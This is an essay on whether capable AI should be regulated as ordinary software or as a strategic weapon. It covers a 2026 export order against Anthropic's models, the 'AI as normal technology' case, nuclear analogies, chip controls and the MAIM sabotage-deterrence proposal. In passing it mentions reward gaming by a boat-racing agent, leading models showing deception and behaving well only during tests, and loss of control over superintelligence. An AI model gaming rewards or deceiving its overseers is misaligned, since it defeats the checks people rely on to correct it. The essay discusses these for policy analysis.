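# Whether Capable AI Can Be Regulated as Ordinary Software or Must Be Treated as a Strategic Weapon

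## The question and the two models of regulation

On 12 June 2026 the United States Commerce Department barred Anthropic, an American AI company, from giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The cloud provider AWS (2026) had announced Fable 5's general release three days earlier. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

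The department used an export control, a rule that requires a government licence before a good, a piece of software or technical knowledge goes to a foreign country or person. It did not publish its letter, so exactly what it controlled is unclear. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that "one way or another" the letter restricted the export of the model, remote use of it, or access through the interface that other programs use. The control may therefore have applied to a file or a service. In either case, the government was worried about a capability, because it thought users could get Fable 5 to find and exploit flaws in other people's software.

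People who work on AI policy disagree about how to classify AI. Some hold that an AI system is a computer program whose effects are limited by what it is connected to, so ordinary law can govern it. Others hold that AI is so general and so easy to copy that public safety and the balance of power between states depend on it, so it needs controls like those on weapons.

### Weights, compute and access

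A capable AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very long list of numbers, which are set by training rather than written by hand. In training, computers repeatedly run the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The finished numbers are called the model's weights, or parameters, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

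Training takes a great deal of compute (computing power and the chips that supply it). The thresholds in draft export rules that China's government issued in October 2026 give a sense of the scale. They include 10^26 arithmetic operations in training and a model size of two trillion parameters, as Shivam (2026) reported in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. One data-centre AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 such operations a second, so it would need about 3,000 years to perform 10^26. Ten thousand chips would need nearly four months at full speed, and longer in practice because real chips do not run at full speed. Only a small number of companies can pay for this, and they are the ones that produce frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

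A trained model is much easier to copy than to make. Two trillion numbers at two bytes each take up four terabytes, which fits on a hard drive from a shop and crosses a fast data-centre connection in about an hour. The second copy costs next to nothing, however much the first one cost, whereas a second kilogram of enriched uranium takes about as much work as the first. Running a copy still takes hardware. Much smaller models run on a laptop, but a model of this size needs a dozen or more data-centre chips just to hold it in memory, and serving millions of users takes vastly more. Compute is therefore needed both to make a model and to use it at scale.

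Because a model is so easy to copy, it matters a great deal who has a copy. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The provider can refuse a request, watch for abuse and cut a user off. It can also add safeguards such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. According to AWS, Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers. The weights behind the public product, Fable 5, therefore still contained the dangerous capabilities, and the classifiers could block access to them because Anthropic ran the service.

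The maker of an open-weight model cannot enforce such a barrier. Anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them, including by training away the refusals, and the developer cannot recall a copy. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the leading American models are currently hosted, while people anywhere can download the leading Chinese ones.

Governments have drawn the legal line between these forms of access in different places. Lawyers at Mayer Brown write in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department had for years not counted remote use of cloud software as an export, so long as no code or technology changed hands. Its June order treated remote use of a model as an export. China's draft rules would cover weights and source code above the thresholds, The Straits Times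 reported in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), while access through websites and apps would, according to Shivam, remain unrestricted.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. A model that only returns text depends on a person to act on it, but the same model with a command line and a network connection can work for hours without one. AWS, for example, advertised Fable 5 as able to work for extended periods without intervention. The claim that a program's effects are limited by its connections is harder to defend for an agent than for a chat window, and how much harder depends on what people connect to the agent.

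### Software rules and weapons rules

The two regulatory models differ mainly in when the law intervenes. Under software law, a developer can usually publish a program without permission. If the program fails or does damage, the developer repairs it, and anyone harmed can go to the courts or a regulator. Weapons law intervenes before any harm occurs, because the damage cannot be repaired afterwards.

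| | Ordinary software | Strategic weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer decides; a few sectors, such as medical devices, require approval | The state builds the weapon itself or licenses those who do |
| Knowledge | Developers often publish it, sometimes with the full source code | The state keeps it secret |
| In use | The developer issues patches; outsiders report flaws, sometimes for a reward | The state counts what exists, and inspectors check materials that could become weapons |
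| After harm | Contract, liability, consumer and sector law | Sanctions or force; the rules aim to prevent any use |
| Across borders | Mostly free trade, with licences for some products | Treaties and export bans |

The software column rests on the assumption that the harm a system can do is limited and that people can correct it afterwards. If so, requiring permission in advance does more harm than good, but if the assumption is false, a patch comes too late. Most of the disagreement over evidence in this debate is about whether the assumption holds for AI.

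Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technology treated as a strategic weapon. A strategic weapon is one whose possession or use can change the balance of power between states, and nonproliferation is the policy of trying to keep such a capability from spreading. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. They think the regime was at least partly enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, which serves as a chokepoint, a scarce input through which governments can control the whole technology.

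The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* discusses another common objection to the nuclear comparison, which is that companies lead the development of AI, whereas states held the risky technology when governments laid the foundations of the nuclear order in the 1950s. Röhrlich is also wary of the idea that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Diplomats and engineers negotiated that line, and most proliferation crises were disputes over where it lay. This weakens the popular argument that AI is too dual-use (usable for both civilian and harmful ends) for nuclear-style rules to make sense, but it doesn't address the copying problem.

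Few actual proposals follow only one approach. By early December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress or in draft, and all three would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model, which follows the weapons approach but without state ownership or secrecy. The draft SAFE AI Act draws on both approaches. It would let the commerce secretary stop a release, and it would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

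In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan offer a finer measure than the two labels. They call an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it is precautionary, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A licensing statute from Congress would be extraordinary in the first two respects. The June letter arguably qualifies on all three, although the department claimed existing statutory authority for it. The measure is useful because it separates how strict a rule is from how a government arrives at it, and much of the anger at the June order was about how the government arrived at it. Anthropic itself wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent process set out in statute.

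### Three questions that the debate runs together

Arguments about AI as software or as a weapon usually mix three questions:

1. What is AI: a tool, a program, or something closer to an actor in its own right?
2. How much harm can it do, in whose hands, and can people undo that harm?
3. Which rules would work, given who holds the technology and how it spreads?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known statement of the software side, Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly present their title as a description of current AI, a prediction about its near future and a prescription for how to treat it. Someone can accept one of these and reject another. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, calls their picture of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct.

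Showing that an AI system is "just a program" settles very little about how dangerous it is. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, are software by anyone's definition, and they have caused billions of dollars of damage. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives little credence to talk of AI consciousness or motives, but still warns that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. A system could also be quite unlike earlier software and still do only modest harm, if it has few connections to other systems and its users watch it.

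The size of the potential harm also doesn't settle which rules would work. The journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's unpredictable risks make it an abnormal technology and so justify extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan, replying in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, agree that AI could be misused. But they argue that controls would delay its spread only briefly, because AI has no physical bottleneck like uranium and rivals can match the best models within months. They would instead fund resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm regardless of who has the capability. How quickly rivals can catch up is an empirical question, but the form of the argument is sound, because a larger danger makes an effective control more valuable without making it easier to achieve.

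The same reply separates two arguments that readers of the 2025 essay had tended to merge. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly because firms must build products and reorganise their work around it. Attackers do not have to reorganise anything, so slow economic change is not evidence of safety from misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, not on the speed of adoption.

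The nature of a technology does not determine its rules either. Reactors and atomic bombs both use nuclear fission, but states govern them very differently. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American reactor operators set up their own body to raise safety standards, and Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends that AI companies follow their example. Such rules for hazardous civil industries fit neither column of the table.

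### Who holds which view, and what they stand to gain

The most prominent academics on the software side are Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton University; Kapoor is also a senior fellow at Mozilla, which develops open-source software. The most vocal advocate in industry is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO on sovereign AI for countries* quotes an interview in which he said that AI "is modern software" and that "Nobody needs atomic bombs, everyone needs AI." At Stanford he called the comparison of Nvidia's chips with atomic bombs stupid, saying that a billion people own the chips and that he would recommend them to his family, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. His argument is fair for a graphics card in a home computer, but it does not address the worry of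 those who support chip controls, which is that a rival army could obtain ten thousand data-centre chips.

Huang has a clear commercial interest. After he lobbied for months, the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By 11 May 2026 the government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Developers of open-weight models have a different stake. Chinese laboratories give up revenue by publishing their weights but gain worldwide adoption and a brand, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. A rule that treated weights as weapons would close off that strategy.

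Some heads of AI laboratories take the other side. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Sam Altman of OpenAI, in Senate testimony in May 2023, named the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for regulating technology. Officials also make nuclear comparisons, often for the opposite purpose. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and a congressional commission on China that in 2024 recommended a programme on the same model. The Manhattan Project built the bomb, whereas the atomic agency exists in part to keep others from building it. An official who calls AI a strategic technology may therefore want to restrain it, develop it first, or both.

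Not all security scholars support the weapons view. Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison helpful for drawing attention to the enormous responsibility one person can hold, such as a president with launch authority or a chief executive who decides on a release, but her larger objection is that it is misdirecting policy. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that domestic AI governance is more urgent than international frameworks.

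The laboratories also have money at stake, though it is harder to say how this affects their position on regulation. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that a recent funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion and that the company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing shortly before the June order. David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, which would mean rules that burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic. Warnings of danger can also advertise a product's power. But the order took Anthropic's two newest models off the market and, in Kahn's judgement, could deter investors. Amodei's comparison of chips with warheads is compatible with his company's complaint about the recall of a "commercial model", because a seller cannot control a chip once it has been shipped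 to a rival state, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off the same evening.

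## The argument that AI is a program with bounded consequences

Hardly anyone on the software side claims that AI is harmless. Their argument is about limits, and it has four steps:

1. An AI system is software.
2. Software acts only through its connections, meaning the accounts, machines and people that receive its output.
3. Deployers choose those connections, and other people defend whatever lies at the far end of them, so the harm has limits.
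4. Ordinary law can handle harms that are limited and correctable.

Few writers defend all four equally. The investor Marc Andreessen relies mostly on the first, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely almost entirely on the third.

### What follows from AI being software

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes AI as "math – code – computers" in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. The essay says that AI uses mathematics and software to teach computers to understand and generate knowledge, and that people control it as they control any technology (AIwire, *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023). Andreessen argues that an AI is a machine with no goals (Shin, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, 2023), and he therefore calls the fear that it will turn on people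 a category error.

The argument correctly describes what AI is made of, but it addresses only the fear that a machine will come to want to hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor recall a boat-racing program that was plainly software and still did not do what its designers wanted. It learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the course. A person with bad intentions can also give a program a harmful goal.

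AI also differs from ordinary software in a way that matters for law. A programmer can read and rewrite the rule that produced a faulty invoice, but the developer of a trained model has to test it to find out what it does, and tests miss things. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help catch the illness before the doctor does. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why new AI spreads slowly in medicine. It also shows that a developer's decision to release a product, which software law relies on, can be based on a test that measured the wrong thing.

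### Capability, power and the speed of adoption

Step 2 is true if people count as connections. A chat model with no tools still affects the world when someone acts on its answer, so the limit on its effects depends partly on how persuasive models become. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interest. They set a demanding standard for persuasion, discounting an experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity after talking to a model, because people often give to charity anyway.

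Most of their case concerns step 3, and it starts by distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. The fear is that rising capability will give AI systems more power, and that people will then lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising, but they would prevent this outcome by not giving capable systems much power. People who worry about superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, doubt that power can be withheld from capable systems. They concentrate instead on giving powerful systems the right goals.

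Keeping power from a capable system needs no scientific breakthrough, in their view. One extreme is to train a model to make safe choices and then trust it. The other is to have a person approve every action, which is so slow that the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor wins. Engineers already use many methods that lie in between:

- auditors check a system before and during its use;
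- monitoring software alerts a person when the system strays from expected behaviour;
- under the rule of "least privilege", a program gets access only to what its task requires;
- designers make its actions reversible where they can;
- a circuit breaker stops everything when the system crosses a preset limit.

The Flash Crash of 2010 is about as good an example as the bounded-consequences argument has. Automated trading at machine speed probably played a part in the crash, but prices largely recovered within the hour, and regulators afterwards introduced new circuit breakers for stock trading.

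Slow adoption gives people time to install such controls. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to rebuild their plants around production lines. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because letting them learn by trial and error would cause crashes. The history is solid, but the adoption figures are now more than two years old. The essay also calls unreliability a major barrier to useful agents. That claim was easier to defend in April 2025, before AWS advertised a model as able to work unattended for long periods.

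Careful deployment must also be profitable. Among the self-driving companies, Waymo has the best safety record and leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of the difference. They concede that the market did not reward safety in social media, because the victim of a car crash knows whom to blame, while researchers still dispute what a news feed does to its readers. They expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media. Step 3 is therefore much stronger for an AI system in a car than for one whose harm nobody can trace.

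Some limits on deploying AI are only financial, and they weaken as prices fall. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the technology podcast Dwarkesh Podcast, gives an example in his March 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. The United States has about 100 million surveillance cameras, and running one frame from each through an openly available model every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year. Patel expects a given level of AI ability to become ten times cheaper every year, which would cut the bill to $300 million in two years. He may be overestimating the speed of the decline, but cheaper AI would remove this limit without any model becoming more capable or any safeguard failing.

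Narayanan and Kapoor look outside the AI system for the limit on deliberate misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the fraud lies in how the attacker combines harmless-looking tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect refusals to remain brittle and would rely instead on email filters, secure browsers and, for biological weapons, checks when someone orders the materials. Defenders can also use AI, as Google did when it built language models into the tools that search open-source software for flaws. This argument is convincing for phishing, which defenders have dealt with for decades. But it changes what step 3 claims, because the limit on harm now depends on the world's defences, which are much better at a large bank than at a small water utility.

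Narayanan and Kapoor treat a catastrophe caused by an AI system acting against its developer's intent as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also argue that an AI system would have to do well in minor roles before anyone gave it an important one. This requirement should catch a system that misreads instructions, but it works less well against one that behaves well only during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they reply that developers can examine the inside of a model and that there are further defences if the first fails.

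Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They think accidents with civilian AI should be compared to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Excluding military AI is a reasonable way to keep an essay to a manageable length, but it means the best-known case for AI as normal technology does not address the use that matters most to people who call AI a strategic weapon.

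### One run and a million copies

"Bounded" can describe a single run of a program or all the runs of all its copies. Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds and lets it pay out at most $10,000 per run. This doesn't limit the total paid out across all runs. Step 4 needs a limit on the total, because that is what courts, insurers and regulators have to deal with.

If N is the number of runs in a day, p the chance that a run goes wrong, and h the most that one failure can cost, then the average daily loss is at most N × p × h. In a hypothetical case with ten million runs a day across many shops, a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and a $10,000 cap on the loss from each failure, there would be an average of ten failures a day. The average daily loss would be at most $100,000, which an insurer could easily cover.

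The average doesn't show how large the loss can be when runs fail together. Copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. If one input defeats all of them, the loss on the worst day is N × h, or $100 billion, even though each run stayed within its cap. Attackers search for such inputs, and once they find one, p is no longer one in a million. Copies of conventional software also share flaws that attackers can exploit in all of them at once.

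Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They blame the concentration of power in one company and want decentralisation. Decentralisation would reduce simultaneous failures if companies used different models, but not if a thousand companies ran copies of the same open-weight model.

Shared weights can also make repair easier. The provider of a hosted model can fix it for every user at once, or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. With an open-weight model, every download copies the flaw, but each holder has to install the fix, and an attacker won't. Whether people can correct the harm therefore depends heavily on who holds the weights, and the word "program" covers both cases.

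Some harms, such as a death or the leak of a medical record, also can't be undone by a patch. Ordinary law can handle irreversible harms that happen a few at a time, as it does with road deaths and dangerous drugs, but it has much more trouble when many happen at once. A limit on each run does not rule that out.

### What the differences from nuclear weapons support

Many critics of the weapons model instead list the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons and conclude that nuclear-style rules do not suit it. Most of these differences appear in three articles by security and policy researchers: *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), written for the London think tank Chatham House; *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*; and *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and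 Kahn, 2025), for the online magazine *AI Frontiers*.

The differences they list support three separate conclusions: AI is less harmful than nuclear weapons, more useful, and harder to contain.

| Difference from nuclear weapons | Who argues it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No hard evidence of catastrophic risk, as of 2023 | Afina and Lewis | Less harmful |
| No mass deaths so far | Klyman and Piliero | Less harmful, to date |
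| Strategic value rises by degrees | Horowitz and Kahn | Less harmful per holder; also harder to contain |
| Uses across the whole economy | All three articles | More useful; also harder to contain |
| No scarce material like enriched uranium | Afina and Lewis; Horowitz and Kahn | Harder to contain |
| Easy copying of finished models | All three articles | Harder to contain |
| Private companies lead development | Klyman and Piliero | Harder to contain |

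Only the conclusion that AI is less harmful directly supports light regulation, and the articles offer the least evidence for it. Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Their claim described the evidence at the time, so it has little bearing on models that companies released three years later. Klyman and Piliero, by contrast, list catastrophic risk among the things AI and nuclear weapons have in common.

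The argument that AI's value is a matter of degree is stronger. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a state with one crude atomic bomb changes how every rival treats it, even if the design is decades old, whereas a state with an old AI model gains no comparable advantage because AI's value depends on how well it performs. They allow that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, though they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. But their argument concerns the balance of power between states. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only a model that can beat the hospital's defences, even if others have better ones. And because AI's value rises by degrees, there is no obvious threshold for a treaty to use as a limit.

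AI's many uses are a reason to weigh the downsides of restricting it, but they are not evidence that its dangerous uses are mild. Horowitz and Kahn point out that physics PhDs also make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because training each physicist takes years, while copying a model takes about an hour.

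Useful and dangerous abilities are also hard to separate in AI. Klyman and Piliero note that a system that helps chemists find new drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. A reactor, by contrast, can produce electricity without any of the steps specific to bomb-making. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarizing a guest's position in an interview, suggested that the nuclear comparison holds only for the parts of the technology that resemble nuclear weapons. This principle is sensible, but only the provider of a hosted model can enforce it.

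The articles are most persuasive on containment. Afina and Lewis explain that inspectors can detect tiny traces of nuclear materials, but software leaves no comparable traces. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, so no government could simply decide to keep the technology to itself.

The articles disagree about whether chips make AI similar to nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero think they do, since advanced AI needs a finite physical input, and the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's supply of computing power. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a few companies dominate chip-making, but smugglers have moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, and better algorithms can partly make up for missing hardware. Horowitz and Kahn think export controls buy time before rivals catch up,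 and how much time depends on how far open models lag behind the best ones. A commenter on their article, who claims to have worked on the non-proliferation agreements of the 1970s and 1980s, objects that control over nuclear materials failed long ago too, since nine countries now have the bomb. But nine is still a small number, and controls can be worth having if they leak slowly.

Even if critics are right that nobody can contain AI, it doesn't follow that AI needs less regulation. Dangerous viruses are also very hard to contain once they are out, which is the main reason the laboratories that study them have strict rules. Difficulty of containment is a good argument against wasting effort on control when the harm is small, but it makes the problem worse when the harm is large, because more people will have the capability and nobody can take it back. The remaining options are to act before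 release, control an earlier input such as chips, or invest in resilience.

None of the three articles recommends leaving AI to ordinary software law. Afina and Lewis suggest oversight like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. Klyman and Piliero want governments to consider requiring risk assessments in secure facilities before deployment, on the model of research into lethal pathogens. Horowitz and Kahn also name the FDA as a model, along with the international bodies for aviation and telecommunications. These researchers reject the nuclear model, but the FDA model is still much stricter than letting developers publish whatever they like, because new drugs need approval before sale. *Analysis of key AI analogies* holds that no single precedent matches AI on the more than fifty dimensions that matter for governance, and the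 researchers' use of several models fits that view.

*AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published by Andreessen's firm, a16z, observes that in 1945 people assumed governments would decide how to use the bomb. An AI company that likens its product to a nuclear weapon therefore invites the question of why a private company should own it.

### Chips, warheads and factories

The best-known quarrel over the nuclear comparison is about chips. NDTV's *'Lunacy': Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip* reported that Amodei made his remark about North Korea at Davos in January 2026. When Patel raised the comparison in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview released on 15 April, Huang called it "lunacy" and a lousy, illogical analogy. He repeated the point at Stanford in May.

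Patel had asked what would happen if China used American chips to train a model as capable as Claude Mythos. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly mundane amount of fairly mundane computing capacity, and that China had plenty of it. If he is right, withholding chips achieves little, but Chinese laboratories also have the hardware to build a model that the US government later considered too dangerous for any foreigner to use. His reply is an argument about containment, and his remark at Stanford that a billion people own Nvidia's graphics chips is an argument about usefulness. Neither shows that a model like Mythos would do little harm in hostile hands.

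Huang argues that American influence grows if the world's AI runs on American hardware. He also said that China's military would avoid American chips, just as the Pentagon avoids Chinese systems. Tom's Hardware countered with public documents showing that Chinese universities with close ties to the country's military industry had acquired servers with Nvidia's A100 chips. That doesn't prove that the military used them, but it makes the military's reluctance hard to rely on as a safeguard.

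*What Happens to Nvidia If Jensen Huang Steps Down?* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Jensen Huang owned roughly 3.5% of Nvidia, which was then worth $5.1 trillion, so his stake was worth about $180 billion. The government also has a financial interest, since NDTV reports that it takes 25% of Nvidia's H200 sales to China. On 12 November, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Resigns After 33 Years, As Interim CEO Steps In* (Lilly, 2026) reported Nvidia's announcement that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect, and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, had become interim chief executive. Unless Huang has sold his shares, he still gains from chip sales.

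Patel also rejects the nuclear comparison, but for different reasons. During a dispute in which the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, some commentators argued that no government would let a private company dictate terms over nuclear weapons. Patel replies in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that a bomb does one thing, while AI resembles industrialisation, which changed the whole economy. Industrialisation produced chemical weapons and aerial bombing, and free societies restricted those weapons without giving the state control of every factory. Patel would treat AI the same way, by banning specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and passing laws against government abuse of AI for surveillance.

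His own list of industrial weapons includes nuclear weapons, for which states went well beyond banning a use and also control the uranium. The history of industrialisation therefore supports ordinary rules for most factories and early controls on a few dangerous inputs. The comparison was supposed to show whether AI has such an input, or a capability that would justify looking for one, but it leaves that question open.

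Patel also reaches his conclusion without believing that the consequences of AI are bounded. He expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce within 20 years, in armies as well as offices, and he calls the development of superintelligence terrifying. He opposes a special regulator because he fears what a government would do with one. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that an administration could use them against a model that criticised its tariffs or refused to help with surveillance. This is a serious argument for keeping the state's powers narrow, but it would hold even if AI were extremely dangerous, so it doesn't show that the danger is small.

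He says his view depends on a prediction that many competing companies will have similar technology. He writes that if a single company gained such a large lead that it could take over the world, it would not be acceptable for that company to be private.

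## The argument that AI is a strategic technology

Patel's exception, a lead so large that its holder could take over the world, is what some people have in mind when they call AI a strategic technology. Others have a more ordinary fear of falling behind, or worry about terrorists more than about states. A strategic technology is one on which a state's power or security heavily depends, and it need not be a weapon. People conclude that AI is one by three routes:

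1. AI adds to economic output and military strength across the board, so a state that lags in AI becomes weaker in general.
2. Copies of capable models give small groups skills that only states or expert teams used to have, such as attacking a power grid or making a pathogen.
3. One state gets so far ahead in AI that it could dominate the others, which threatens their survival.

These claims support different policies. A state that wants general strength should get its firms and armed forces to use AI as widely as possible. A state that fears terrorists should keep certain models out of their hands. A state that fears a rival's lead will want to slow the rival down. Publishing a strong model's weights helps adoption but makes misuse harder to prevent. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on AI that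 could match people at most kinds of thinking, also distinguishes the danger to the nuclear balance from the spread of destructive skills.

### Superintelligence Strategy

All three routes appear in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published in March of that year. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Their strategy has one part for each route:

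- Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making more AI chips at home, since most of the best ones come from Taiwan.
- Nonproliferation means keeping AI that can serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would keep track of advanced chips much as they account for enriched uranium, and developers would guard model weights against theft and add safeguards to their models.
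- Deterrence means threatening to disable any rival project that aims at dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

MAIM starts from a dilemma for the state that is behind. If its rival builds a superintelligence and controls it, the rival may quickly develop weapons that nobody can resist. The paper compares the rival in this case to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, including the rival's allies. The lagging state therefore has a reason to stop the project in either case, and it can't rely on a promise of peaceful use, because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

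In outline, the mechanism begins with intelligence agencies watching the rival's laboratories for a project heading towards dominance. The main warning sign is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The watching state warns its rival to stop. If the rival carries on, insiders or hackers covertly spoil the training run so that it produces a poor model. The state then moves to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and after that possibly to missile strikes on data centres. A rival that expects this response should decide not to start the project.

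Hendrycks and his co-authors think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI powers, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they recommend that states discuss their red lines, agree on an order of escalation, and leave their data centres exposed enough that a rival could stop a project without starting a war.

Their nonproliferation and deterrence policies conflict over security. A laboratory that guards its weights perfectly keeps out terrorists, but it also keeps out the foreign spies on whom MAIM depends. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) therefore lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity as one step a supporter of MAIM might take. A laboratory could in theory stop criminals while remaining open to the best state hackers, but that level of security would be hard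 to get right, and a state that steals the weights may not keep them to itself.

### What a threat of sabotage needs

A threat of this kind can deter a rival only if four conditions hold:

- Visibility: the threatening state can see what the rival's project is doing.
- A red line: both sides have a workable idea of what would trigger an attack.
- Credibility: the rival believes that the attack would really come.
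- A vulnerable target: the attack would set the project back by a useful amount of time.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all then at the research organisation RAND, criticised MAIM on most of these points in a joint essay. Mazarr later restated their objections and proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja answered the joint essay and several other critiques in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025).

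The critics are strongest on the condition of visibility. Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, recalls that Washington learned of the first Soviet atomic test from radioactive particles caught in paper filters on British and American weather aircraft, and that some senior officials still refused to believe the result. He expects nothing comparable to reveal a superintelligence, and he notes that the efficiency of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Americans who thought they knew the state of the competition. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same objection.

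Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger. It doesn't show that MAIM would work, because a state can't threaten a project it hasn't noticed. Data centres are easy to find, but from outside, one used to serve customers looks much like one used to design the next model. Hendrycks and Khoja propose verification as a remedy, including checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections. Both governments would have to agree to inspections, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the pressure of deterrence to make them agree.

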